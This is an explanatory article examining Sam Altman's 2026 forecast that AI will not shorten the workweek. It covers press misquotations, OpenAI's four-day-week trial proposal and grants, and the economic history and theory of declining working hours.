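# Sam Altman's forecast that AI will not shorten the workweek

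## What did Altman say about AI and the workweek?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Ti Morse that he does not expect artificial intelligence to create the very short workweek that technology was long supposed to bring. He argued that people always want more, compare themselves with others, and like to be useful. He expects them to stay busy even after superintelligence arrives, AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work.

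The hope that machines will free people from work is much older than AI, but AI companies have revived it, and OpenAI itself proposed trials of a 32-hour, four-day week three months before the interview. Altman's forecast therefore annoyed many people. Someone can believe that everyone should work less and still predict that nobody will, but some of the annoyance came from confusing whether working hours will fall with whether people want them to fall or whether they should.

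### The conversation with Ti Morse

Morse interviews company founders, many of them hardware makers, on a podcast called *Relentless*. The full title in Morse's listing for the episode, *Sam Altman* (2026), is "Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup", which suggests that the workweek was a side topic in the conversation of about 70 minutes. The listing and Morse's *Relentless* page on the directory radio.at both give the date as July 25, 2026. Neither includes a transcript, so the wording in circulation comes from journalists who quoted the recording, and their quotations agree where they overlap.

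Some weeks later, Hola's *Sam Altman has bad news for anyone hoping AI will lead to* (2026) published the longest set of quotations. Altman started with the old promise that technology would let people work less and enjoy more leisure, and he granted that "it has gone in that direction." He thought people have more free time than "at many previous points in history" and, in many ways, a higher quality of life. But he said that somehow we "never get the promise of the four-hour workweek at mass scale", and he did not expect AI to change that.

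Altman's explanation was more about human wants and competition than technology. He said that as people become able to do more, "our expectations go up", and they think of new things to make for each other and to want for themselves. He told Morse that he "really admires" this. He also described life as something like "a relative game", a phrase quoted in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026). In this game, people pay close attention to how they are doing compared with everyone else, and he said this competition drives the economy. 长江云新闻's *奥特曼回应AI提高生产力人却更忙了奥特曼称AI会让人越来越忙* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report by The Paper, reports him adding that the competition will not stop.

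Altman had expressed this view about comparison in an earlier talk at Google, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Winding Path of Progress*. He described people as "basically insensitive" to the absolute quality of their lives and extremely sensitive to how they compare with their neighbors. He argued then that if people notice relative differences above all, a democracy needs economic growth that makes everyone's life better every year. On Morse's podcast, he instead used the same trait to explain why growth does not turn into free time.

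Besides rivalry, Altman cited people's desire to be useful to one another, which he expects to last. When Morse asked whether human work would still matter once AI does so much of it, Altman said that people will, for example, value cooking for each other "long after robots can do a great job". He predicted "lots of great jobs" and plenty of intellectual fulfillment, though he conceded that most jobs will have to adapt more than it seems they should. He said that after superintelligence people will be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be", and that they will complain about it but secretly be happy.

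### Four hours or four days?

Altman gave the figure of four hours a week, which is also in the title of *The 4-Hour Workweek*, a 2007 bestseller by the American entrepreneur Tim Ferriss that taught readers to leave office life by automating and outsourcing their work. Altman did not name the book in any passage the press quoted. He may have had it in mind, or he may have used a familiar phrase as shorthand for a life with almost no work.

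Several outlets changed Altman's "four-hour" figure. Hola put a "four-day workweek" in its headline, above an article in which Altman says "four-hour". TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?*, an opinion piece by Mike Moore, did the same, and 长江云新闻 opened by saying that AI will not begin a golden age of four-day weeks. At TechSpot, Rob Thubron wrote that Altman had explained why people are not working four-hour days. But the Argentine site iProfesional kept the four hours in *El dueño de ChatGPT explicó por qué no habrá semana laboral* (2026).

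These are very different forecasts. Compared with a standard 40-hour week, a four-hour week is a 90% cut, five four-hour days (20 hours) are a 50% cut, and a four-day week of 32 hours is a 20% cut. Anyone who rules out the 20% cut also rules out the 90% cut, but average hours could fall to 32 in every rich country and Altman's remark about the four-hour workweek would still be correct. Doubting that most people could ever take Fridays off is a much bolder position than doubting that they will soon work four hours a week, which is hardly controversial.

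Altman does not mention a four-day week, or any number of workdays, in the quoted passages. He could have done so elsewhere in the hour-long conversation without any journalist repeating it, but that seems unlikely, since a writer who put "four-day" in the headline would have had a strong reason to quote the remark.

Altman's reasons could still apply more broadly than his stated forecast. If people's growing wants and rivalry with their neighbors work as he describes, they would count against a modest cut in hours, perhaps even a four-day week, as well as a drastic one. Hola also paraphrases him as thinking that AI will raise productivity and benefit more people even if they keep working the same hours. But people in the past also wanted more and competed with each other, and Altman concedes that their leisure grew anyway. Those motives may slow the fall in hours, but by his account they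 have not prevented it.

*Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to* (Tangermann, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, left out that concession. TechSpot and TechRadar exaggerated it, making Altman appear to claim that people have more leisure now than at any other time in history. He had said "many previous points", which allows for periods when people worked less than they do today.

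Headlines also changed the meaning of Altman's remark about being busier. He said people will be busier than they had expected to be in a world of superintelligence, and many of them expected not to be busy at all. Someone who expected no work and ended up working 25 hours a week would fit that description. The Chinese headline turned this comparison into a trend, with AI making people busier and busier. Futurism's headline added the word "never", although Altman had said only that he did not expect a change.

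"Four-day week" is a loose term. Here it means about 32 hours of work over four days with no cut in pay, unless stated otherwise. A compressed week also has four working days but keeps the usual hours, often 40, so an employee might work four ten-hour days and have Friday off. Because total hours do not fall, a compressed week is not evidence either way about whether technology reduces work.

The most important measure for Altman's forecast is weekly hours, the average hours of paid work per employed person per week. If ten people each work 40 hours and two of them move to 20-hour part-time jobs, the average falls to 36, although the other eight work as long as before. The measure also leaves out anyone without a job. Thubron and Moore both joked that workers who lost their jobs to AI now have all the free time they could want, but a layoff does not shorten the average week of the people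 who remain employed.

### Five claims

Altman's remarks contain at least five separate claims, and the evidence for them is of different kinds.

1. **AI will not bring the promised short week.** This is the forecast itself. Taken literally it concerns a four-hour week "at mass scale", so a few people who manage one would not refute it. Altman attached no date.
2. **Wants grow with productive capacity.** When people can make more, they come to expect more, and they invent new things to want.
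3. **People judge themselves against others, and this competition drives the economy.** The first half is a statement about psychology. The second is about economics, and it could be false even if the first is true.
4. **People want to be useful to each other.** Altman expects this desire to survive even when machines can do the job well, as with cooking.
5. **People will complain of being busy but secretly be happy.** This is a prediction about feelings, and an awkward one to check, because it treats what people say about their workload as a poor guide to how they feel.

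Claims 2, 3 and 4 are Altman's reasons for claim 1, but they do not prove it. For example, growing wants keep hours long only if they grow about as fast as productivity. The hours a society needs to work are roughly the amount it wants to produce divided by the amount it can produce in an hour. If AI doubled output per hour and people wanted twice as much as before, a 40-hour week would stay at 40 hours. If they wanted only 50% more, 30 hours would be enough. Altman did not estimate how fast either wants or productivity would grow. People might also want more free time.

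The desire to be useful does not necessarily lead to a long workweek, because useful work is not always paid. Cooking for friends, for example, keeps a person busy but does not count toward weekly hours. If people spent 15 hours a week at their jobs and 30 on cooking, coaching and caring for relatives, claim 4 would hold, and perhaps claim 5 as well, but the workweek would be very short by the usual measure.

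Claim 1 could equally turn out true for reasons Altman did not give. Employers might keep the gains from AI as profit or ask for more output in the same hours, and the week would then stay long whether or not people enjoyed it.

### The press reaction

Most of the English-language commentary was skeptical, and the prediction of secret happiness drew the sharpest replies. Thubron objected that Altman seems to assume everyone has a satisfying career with room for creativity. People in monotonous or depressing jobs, he wrote, would surely want fewer hours for the same pay. This is a strong objection to claim 5, and it raises the issue of pay, which the quoted remarks do not mention. It is weaker against claim 1, since people in dull jobs may badly want shorter hours and still not get them. Thubron also pointed to trials of four-day weeks in several countries, and to Senator Bernie Sanders's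 argument that workers should get back the time AI saves them.

Tangermann was angrier. He took Altman to be telling people that they would be happier if they kept their heads down and kept grinding, and he called the happiness prediction a slap in the face from a man who had helped damage the job market. Tangermann was treating a forecast as advice. Altman does not say in the quoted passages that people *should* work long hours, although his admiration for their endless wants comes close to approval. Tangermann also argued that AI already makes employees work harder and burns them out. If he is right, that supports Altman's forecast about hours but weakens the one about happiness.

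Moore complained that Altman's views on AI and work often change with the situation, though his examples concern jobs more than hours. In May 2026 Altman expected AI's effect on employment to become noticeable within a few years, and days later he said he would be "delighted to be wrong" about its effect on human jobs. He had thought AI would eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had. These statements are more consistent than Moore allows, since a person can expect an effect and also admit that it is taking longer than they thought.

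One of the quotations Moore collected does bear on the workweek, though. Altman said the predictions OpenAI made when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic consequences. A forecast about how long people will work is a prediction about those consequences.

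## Does the forecast contradict OpenAI's own four-day-week proposal?

The forecast does not strictly contradict the proposal. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested trials of a 32-hour week, and in July Altman doubted that most people would ever get a four-hour week. His reasons fit the proposal less well, because if people always want more and are happier busy, as he believes, there is less reason to offer them a day off.

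### What OpenAI proposed

The proposal appeared on April 6 in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper of policy ideas for a world approaching superintelligence. OpenAI's newsletter from the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and resilience. One of the economic ideas, "efficiency dividends for workers", would pass on the productivity gains from AI as better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours, and the four-day week was one option under it.

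NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* reproduces the key sentence of the proposal. OpenAI wanted companies and unions to have an incentive to run temporary trials of a 32-hour, four-day week at full pay, while holding output and service levels constant. Afterward, they would turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers could bank for later, or both. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes a condition from the same part of the paper, that workers' benefits should improve "when routine workload declines and operating costs fall". OpenAI was proposing a way to share gains once they exist, not asking every employer to adopt a four-day week immediately.

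Holding output constant is a demanding test. To get 40 hours' work done in 32, a worker has to produce 25% more per hour. If AI raised output per hour by only 10%, the same work would still take a little over 36 hours. A company that only just passed the test would get the same output for the same wage bill, and its staff would get the whole productivity gain as free time. Most employers would probably rather keep some of that gain, which may be why OpenAI thought they needed an incentive.

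The sentence does not specify the incentive or who would pay for it. It names no employer or union, sets no dates, and does not commit OpenAI to running a trial itself. In August a former technical employee told the BBC that OpenAI had not tried a four-day week while they were there, and described weekend work and "crisis meetings", according to TechSpot. But that person left in 2025, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026), so they could not have known what OpenAI did after it published the proposal. OpenAI did not respond to the BBC.

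### Where the grants went

Along with the paper, OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models to support work that built on the paper's ideas. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses. In the application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), OpenAI asked each organization which of the proposals it would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so a group could have applied to study the four-day week or to argue against it.

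OpenAI announced the winners on August 17, about three weeks after the podcast. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes 14 projects that will share $1 million plus credits, run for six months and report in 2027. Several take up other economic ideas from the paper. For instance, the Tax Foundation will study how AI changes the sources of public revenue, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits tied to a person instead of a job.

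None of the 14 summaries mentions a shorter workweek. The closest is from the Centre for European Policy Studies, which will examine how workers, firms and regions in Europe divide the productivity gains from AI. Shorter hours could come up there as a way for workers to receive their share, though the summary refers only to social investment and safety nets. Another grant goes to a joint commission of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, which Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, describes as conservative and liberal, respectively. The commission will match policy responses to different levels of disruption, and those responses could in principle include a shorter week. The grants average about $71,000, which can pay for studies but hardly for incentives to employers.

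### Was the paper public relations?

Several critics doubted from the start that OpenAI's paper would bring about the changes it proposed. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that such fundamental changes to society would need heavy political work and would not happen just because a company had listed them. In a post quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"*, he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the AI industry to spend its lobbying money on promoting such an agenda instead. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that the ideas were not wrong but mostly old, and that there was a gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms to achieve them.

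The artist and researcher Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compared the paper with the company's lobbying record. OpenAI now recommends audits and incident reporting for advanced AI, but in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required both. Salvaggio conceded that the company may have objected to the details, or to a state making the rules.

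Other readers were kinder. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the debate but that its paper deserved serious attention. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* described the paper as more visionary and comprehensive than anything governments had produced.

Salvaggio's evidence concerns safety rules and does not show that OpenAI ever worked against shorter hours. Feliz's complaint fits the workweek passage much better, because the passage gives no mechanism beyond the word "incentivise", and the grants did not add one. The trials could still be worth running even if OpenAI proposed them for self-serving reasons.

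### Did Altman back the four-day week?

Headlines credited Altman with the four-day week. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess sounds like Jamie Dimon's*, included "a 4-day workweek and a big new tax on rich people like him". The Axios (2026) column listed the four-day week among "Altman's most provocative ideas", although the entry attributes the suggestion to OpenAI. Altman told Axios of the whole collection, "Some will be good. Some will be bad", but in the quotations Axios printed, he did not say whether the four-day week was a good idea or a bad one. The comparison with Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, is a little off, because Dimon expects AI to cut the workweek to three and a half days and Altman has declined to make that kind of forecast.

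The same afternoon, Altman discussed the paper at the OpenAI Forum, the company's discussion series, with Joshua Achiam and Adrien Ecoffet, two colleagues who had worked on such questions. According to the transcript, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he credited the researchers with the paper's contents, which he called "early ideas to start a discussion". When the moderator later asked how people might share in the gains from AI, Altman talked about wide access to computing power, taxes on work done by AI, help for people between jobs, and new ways to own part of the gains. He did not mention working hours, and he said that perhaps "no change at all is required".

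Another panelist then brought up the 32-hour week. The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable, but the remark is a reply to Altman's. The panelist saw the shorter week as a "counter-cyclical" measure to introduce alongside extra unemployment insurance if AI disrupts the economy, and warned that many such measures would be quite disruptive in today's world.

That is a different argument for shorter hours from the paper's. An efficiency dividend rewards workers when their company needs less labor for the same output. A countercyclical measure is meant to soften an economic shock, presumably by spreading the remaining work over more people, and governments might want it in industries with no gains to share. OpenAI's staff had apparently not decided which of the two they meant.

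Altman promoted the paper, and as chief executive he shares responsibility for it. But he did not personally recommend a four-day week in the press interviews or at the Forum. Anyone who accuses him of reversing his position in July is assuming a firmer commitment than he made in April.

### Had he changed his mind?

Tangermann argued that the podcast was part of a wider shift in what tech leaders say about AI. They used to promise that it would free people from work, and now they say it will let people do more. Altman's older writing partly supports his argument.

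In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. He wanted to tax large companies and land and pay the proceeds to all adult citizens. He thought people would still have jobs and would discover new ones, but that AI would also free them to spend more time with those they care about, enjoy art and nature, or work for the social good. He gave no figure for the workweek, but he presented free time as one of the benefits.

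By 2025 the emphasis had changed. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* describes how quickly people get used to progress: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He mentions scientists who say AI has made them two or three times more productive, and he is interested in this because research could go faster. He does not consider that the scientists could work fewer hours instead. He expected people to find new things to do and want, and their expectations to rise as fast as their abilities, which is nearly what he told Morse a year later.

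Altman expressed similar views on the day OpenAI published the four-day-week proposal. At the Forum he said that he used to wonder when the company would have enough computing power, but now doubts it ever will, because demand for cheap and capable AI is effectively "uncapped". He also seems to be the panelist who described visiting a robot café and being surprised that he missed the barista. On the podcast he made the same point, using home cooking as his example.

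Most of the shift in Altman's view came between 2021 and 2025. He already believed that people's wants are endless when OpenAI proposed the four-day-week trials.

### Can the forecast and the proposal both stand?

The simplest defense of Altman is that his forecast describes what will happen if nobody intervenes, and OpenAI's proposal is an intervention. A transport planner can predict worse traffic and propose a bus lane in the same report. On this reading, the forecast even supports the proposal, because employers would not need an incentive to try a shorter week if AI were going to bring one anyway. OpenAI also asked only for trials, which make most sense when nobody knows the result.

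But this defense has a weakness. Altman based his forecast on human nature, on wants that grow and rivalry that does not stop, and did not make it conditional on whether governments or employers acted. A time-limited trial will not change either the wants or the rivalry. Suppose AI makes a company's staff 25% more productive. Under OpenAI's terms, they would produce as much as before and take the gain as time off. If Altman is right about wants, many of them would rather have more pay, and their customers would rather have more output. The efficiency dividend allows for the workers' preference, because higher pay is one of its three forms, but then nobody's week gets shorter. The argument from rivalry is less clear-cut, because some economists cite rivalry as a reason for a common limit on hours.

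His prediction that people will be busy and secretly happy is harder to reconcile with the proposal. If it is true of paid work, they would gain little from a day off, and the trials would lose much of their purpose. The trials would still have some purpose, because people can be just as busy on a day off with children or a choir. And even if 70% of employees were content with five days, the other 30% would still value a four-day week.

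Another reason for the proposal, apart from happiness, is to limit capital's power over labor. Altman said at the Forum that capitalism depends on a certain balance between labor and capital, and that the current system will not work if this gets "totally out of whack". Angelo reports that Altman also cited to Axios a senior Republican's worry that capital would end up with "way too much leverage". An efficiency dividend is one way to counter this, since it gives workers part of a gain that their employer could otherwise keep.

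But this worry, which Altman raised in April, fits poorly with his explanation on the podcast in July that the workweek will stay long because of what people want. If employers gain that much leverage, workers' desires might not count for much. Employers will largely decide whether AI's gains turn into time off, and a long workweek will no longer be good evidence of what workers want. The two explanations predict the same hours but call for different responses. If people choose to stay busy, they don't need a shorter week, but if they lack the power to choose, the trials OpenAI suggested are a rather weak first step.

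## Did earlier technology shorten the workweek?

Earlier technology did shorten the workweek, but unevenly. Americans with full-time jobs outside farming worked about 62 hours a week in 1870 and 42 in 1950. Since then, while computers and the internet spread, their week has shrunk by only a few hours. Western Europeans kept reducing their hours for longer and took much of the extra time off as holidays.

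### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The best-known prediction of a short workweek is in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He wrote it during the Depression to persuade readers that the long-run trend was much better than the slump made it seem. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, points out that the essay makes two forecasts, one about productivity and one about hours.

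Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher after a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition held, since the Second World War began in 1939 and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since 1930. Output per person still grew about as much as he expected. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) uses 2% a year as a rough average for productivity growth and 0.4% a year for the fall in hours. Over a century, those rates multiply output per hour by about seven and output per person by almost five, both within Keynes's range.

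People generally misquote Keynes's forecast about working hours, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* Keynes thought most people would still want some work to be content, so he suggested sharing out whatever was left in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He did not calculate that the economy would need 15 hours a week from everyone. Altman also believes people want to be useful, but Keynes thought three hours a day would be enough for most of them. Keynes set aside the needs that depend on outdoing other people, which he admitted might have no limit.

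Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week looked less strange in 1930 than it does now. The full-time week in Britain had fallen from 56 hours in 1913 to 47 in 1929. If it had kept falling at the same percentage rate for another hundred years, it would have reached about 16 hours. Keynes does not make this calculation in his essay, and it would have been risky, because most of the fall came from a single change, the eight-hour day.

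Other forecasters of the period, including the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the inventor Buckminster Fuller, made similar predictions, and some people talked of a four-hour or even a two-hour day. Even a two-hour day, worked five days a week, makes a ten-hour week, which is much longer than the four-hour week that Altman ruled out.

### From 60 hours to 40

Industrial technology at first made people work more. *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, an OECD chapter by Gilmore, summarizes studies of Britain before the Industrial Revolution. They suggest that town workers worked 10 to 12 hours a day but only 150 to 200 days a year. During the Industrial Revolution, this rose to more than 300 days, which increased annual hours from between 1,500 and 2,400 to 3,000 or more. The estimates are rough, but the low end of the pre-industrial range is less than the average American works today,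 which fits Altman's careful wording about leisure in the past.

The long decline came afterward. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, collected weekly hours for full-time workers outside agriculture in 14 countries. These are their figures for four of them:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1938 | 1950 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 39.1 |
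| United Kingdom | 56.9 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| France | 66.1 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 40.7 |
| Germany | 67.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 41.6 |

The workweek shortened unevenly. It fell by 9 to 14 hours in all four countries from 1913 to 1929, more than it had fallen in most of them over the previous four decades. The Depression caused the very short American and French weeks of 1938, which lengthened again after the war.

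The workweek of full-time American factory workers has hardly changed since the 1950s. Gilmore found that the average manufacturing week in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was 40 hours in both the 1950s and the 2000s. In Western Europe, it fell from 45 hours to 38 over the same period. Gilmore also found that once a country's output passes about $20,000 per person, its manufacturing week stays close to 40 hours even as the country grows richer.

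*Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labor research institute JILPT, gives more recent OECD figures that cover all workers and the whole year. Between 1985 and 2024, average annual hours fell by 20% in Germany, from 1,666 to 1,331, by 10% in France and by 6% in Britain. In the United States they fell by less than 5%, from 1,882 to 1,796. The average Swede worked slightly more in 2024 than in 1985, and the average Briton slightly more than in 2010. JILPT warns that countries measure hours in different ways, so it is safer to compare trends than levels.

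Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, argues that AI will not shorten the workweek because earlier technology did little to shorten it. The average American workweek fell from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 now. Schawbel attributes this four-hour drop to "nearly a century of technological progress", from electrification to the computer, the internet and the cloud. But a comparison that begins in 1950 leaves out the decades when electricity reached the factories and the workweek fell fastest.

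### Part-time work, holidays, school and retirement

The 34-hour average includes part-time workers, who were rare before 1913 and between the wars. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), about 18% of American workers were part-time, against 10.6% in South Korea, which by itself lowers the American average. Because the factory week stayed at about 40 hours, at least some of the four hours Schawbel counts probably came from more people working part-time rather than from a shorter standard week.

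Holidays explain much of the difference in annual work hours between the United States and Europe. Huberman and Minns count vacation days and public holidays together. Germans had 13 such days in 1870, 29 in 1950 and about 42 in 2000, while Americans had 4, 18 and 20. They estimate that the extra days off explained 45% of the gap in annual hours between Germany and the United States in 2000, and the shorter German workweek only about 5%. Longer vacations give Germans much more free time but do not shorten the weeks they work, and Altman's forecast was about the workweek.

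Time spent on education grew too little between 1900 and 2005 to account for the fall in Americans' working hours. Longer education could reduce the hours worked per person without giving anyone more leisure, since studying is work too. But Boppart and Krusell cite estimates that Americans' average time in school and on homework grew by less than two hours a week over that period.

More of the gains from technology may have gone into longer retirement than into a shorter workweek. *The 15‐Hour Week* (Crafts, 2022) estimates that the time a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011. People lived longer and had many more years of retirement. Crafts thinks this increase is rather more than Keynes would have expected. Longer retirement also helps explain why Keynes was wrong about the workweek, because people who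 want 20 years of retirement have to save for it, and they can't easily do that on 15 hours' pay.

Paid work also spread to more people, mainly women. In the postwar United States, hours per worker fell, but total hours of paid work per person of working age show no clear downward trend. For example, a couple with two 36-hour jobs does 24 more hours of paid work a week than a couple in which one partner works 48 hours and the other has no paid job, even though each worker's week is 12 hours shorter.

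### Why higher pay can mean more work or less

Technology that raises output per hour usually raises hourly pay too, at least eventually. Economists divide the effect of higher pay on working hours into two parts.

Someone who earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours makes $800 a week. If their pay rises to $25 an hour, each hour off costs them $25 in lost wages instead of $20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But they can also earn their old $800 in 32 hours, so they can afford more free time (the income effect). If the two effects cancel out, they keep working 40 hours and take the whole raise as money. If the income effect is a bit stronger, they might work 38 hours for $950 and have both more money and more free time.

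For decades, most macroeconomists used models in which the income and substitution effects cancel exactly, largely because hours per person had been flat in the postwar United States. Boppart and Krusell argue that this flat period was the exception. In data for many countries going back to 1870, they found that hours fell by a little less than half a percent a year, enough to halve them in about 150 years. An income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect would produce that pattern.

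Boppart and Krusell use two rough averages, 2% annual growth in productivity and a 0.4% annual fall in hours, to calculate an elasticity of about 0.2, meaning that each 1% rise in productivity reduces hours by about 0.2%. Income then rises by about 0.8%. Altman's second claim is that wants grow with productive capacity. If Boppart and Krusell are right, wants have grown about four-fifths as fast as productivity, and the remaining fifth of the productivity gain became free time.

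Other estimates are similar or lower. Huberman and Minns found that for men in the late 19th century, 10% higher wages went with a workweek about 1% shorter, an elasticity of 0.1. Boppart and Krusell cite a 1966 comparison of 18 countries that also gave an elasticity near 0.1, and a more recent study of American households whose estimates imply 0.18.

The theory implies that well-paid people should work shorter hours than badly paid people, but many economists believe they work longer hours. Boppart and Krusell answer that the data are less clear than they seem, and that people who dislike effort may both work fewer hours and earn lower wages. They admit that this needs more work.

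### How productive would people have to be?

The elasticity gives a rough estimate of how much productivity must rise to shorten the week. If weekly hours are proportional to productivity raised to the power −0.2, going from 40 hours to 32 requires productivity to rise by a factor of (40/32)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.05. This would take about 56 years at 2% annual growth and 12 years at 10%. Going from 40 hours to four would require productivity to rise by a factor of (40/4)<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000.

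Postwar US data suggest a smaller elasticity. Boppart and Krusell report that weekly hours per American worker outside farming fell by about 0.21% a year between 1970 and 2015. If productivity grew by 2% a year, the elasticity was about 0.1. The table illustrates both elasticities, starting from a 40-hour week, and does not predict when hours will fall.

| New week | Elasticity 0.2: rise in productivity | Years at 2% / 10% growth | Elasticity 0.1: rise in productivity | Years at 2% / 10% growth |
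|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3.05-fold | 56 / 12 | 9.3-fold | 113 / 23 |
| 20 hours | 32-fold | 175 / 36 | 1,024-fold | 350 / 73 |
| 15 hours | 135-fold | 248 / 51 | about 18,000-fold | 495 / 103 |
| 4 hours | 100,000-fold | 581 / 121 | 10 billion-fold | 1,163 / 242 |

The lower rows extrapolate the rule far beyond the data. Nobody knows how people would behave if they were a thousand times more productive, and a relationship that held between 1870 and 2015 could break down long before productivity rose that much.

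The calculation also assumes that pay rises as fast as productivity. If productivity grows by 2% a year but pay by only 1%, workers' incomes take twice as long to triple, and the 32-hour week is 112 years away instead of 56. Boppart and Krusell note that the median American wage has not grown much in recent decades, and people whose pay is not rising have no extra income that would lead them to work less.

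Stagnant pay could also explain why the American elasticity looks so small. If typical pay rose by 1% a year after 1970 instead of 2%, the observed fall in hours would again imply an elasticity of about 0.2. Hours would then have fallen less in America because pay grew more slowly, not because Americans are keener on work than people elsewhere.

The 10% columns treat fast growth as ordinary growth sped up, but the pace itself may affect how much people work. In the model in *Technological Growth and Hours in the Long Run*, slower productivity growth leads to shorter hours because people consume more of what they produce. A one-percentage-point drop in the growth rate lowers hours by 0.35% to 3.4%, depending on the assumptions. By the same logic, a jump to 10% growth, which some people expect from AI, would raise hours and partly offset the reduction that comes from higher income.

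### Who made the 40-hour week?

The income effect explains why richer workers might want shorter hours, but employees usually can't set their own hours. The standard week had to change, and unions, voters and lawmakers all helped change it.

Unions often led the campaigns for a shorter day. Huberman and Minns argue that the spread of the vote also helped in Europe. Belgium adopted universal male suffrage in 1893, and a series of laws limiting hours followed. Huberman and Minns estimate that the Dutch week would have been about two hours shorter in 1880 if as many people had voted in the Netherlands as in France, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Right after the First World War, most Western countries passed laws for an eight-hour day, which meant a 48-hour week with six working days.

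The United States and Britain both had a workweek of about 48 hours by 1929, though neither ratified the eight-hour standard sponsored by the new International Labour Organization. The United States also had no general federal law limiting working hours. Huberman and Minns quote the economic historian Robert Margo, who attributed the American cuts in hours mostly to bargains between workers and employers.

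During the Depression, shorter hours became a way to share out scarce jobs. In April 1933 the US Senate passed a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama that would have banned interstate trade in goods made by people who worked more than six hours a day or five days a week. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, supported this 30-hour week. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration preferred a broader recovery law, and the bill died in the House.

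Congress settled on a longer week in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Employers had to pay covered workers time and a half for any hours above 44 a week, and from 1940 for any above 40. The law allowed long weeks but made them expensive. The threshold is still 40 hours, as Schawbel points out.

When the act passed, American production workers already averaged only about 37 hours a week, because of the Depression and the government's encouragement of work sharing, so the act did not bring the week down to 40. It may have mattered more when demand returned. The week could have gone back to the 48 hours of 1929, but in 1950 it was 42. The fixed threshold may also have helped keep the week at 40 in later decades, since an employer saves no overtime pay by cutting the week from 40 hours to 35.

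Economists disagree about how much of the decline to credit to law and how much to income, mainly because countries were extending the vote, allowing unions and regulating factories as they grew rich. Boppart and Krusell believe that institutions adapt over long periods to what people want. If so, richer workers got their free time through the eight-hour laws. Gilmore's data fit this view less well, because incomes grew fairly gradually while hours fell in steps, first with the eight-hour day and later with the five-day week. Rising incomes may have created the demand for each step, but they do not explain the timing.

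Economists disagree about why Europeans work shorter hours than Americans. Edward Prescott attributed the gap to high European taxes, while Alberto Alesina and two colleagues pointed to unions and labor regulation. Huberman and Minns think the gap is older than modern taxes or welfare states. They compare the United States around 1910 with France in 1950, when the two had similar incomes per person, and find that the Americans worked far longer. They suggest that Americans lived closer to their jobs, which made each extra day of work less of a burden.

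That comparison is weaker than it looks because France in 1950 had already been through the eight-hour reforms, while the United States in 1910 had not. In 1913, French and American workers both averaged about 2,900 hours a year. Huberman and Minns's evidence on unions is also mixed. Across countries, they find that stronger unions are associated with shorter hours, but within countries over time after 1970, stronger unions are associated with slightly longer hours, although their text describes the relationship as negative. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses the history of New Zealand to dispute both their methods and their doubts about using government policy to shorten hours in countries like the United States.

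### How well does Altman's forecast fit this record?

Altman's literal forecast fits the historical record very well. Nothing in the past 150 years suggests that ordinary productivity growth will bring a four-hour week at mass scale, and even Keynes's 15-hour week would take centuries at the usual pace. The record does not support the stronger idea that people's wants always use up the whole gain from higher productivity. In most rich countries, people have taken part of that gain as free time.

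The prospects for a four-day week depend on whether one counts the average week or the full-time week. The average American week is already 34 hours. With an elasticity of 0.2 and 2% growth, it would fall to 32 hours in about 15 years, or in about 30 with the smaller elasticity. But this could happen because more people work part-time, while full-time workers still work five days. For full-time workers, half a century of 40-hour weeks is good evidence for Altman's forecast.

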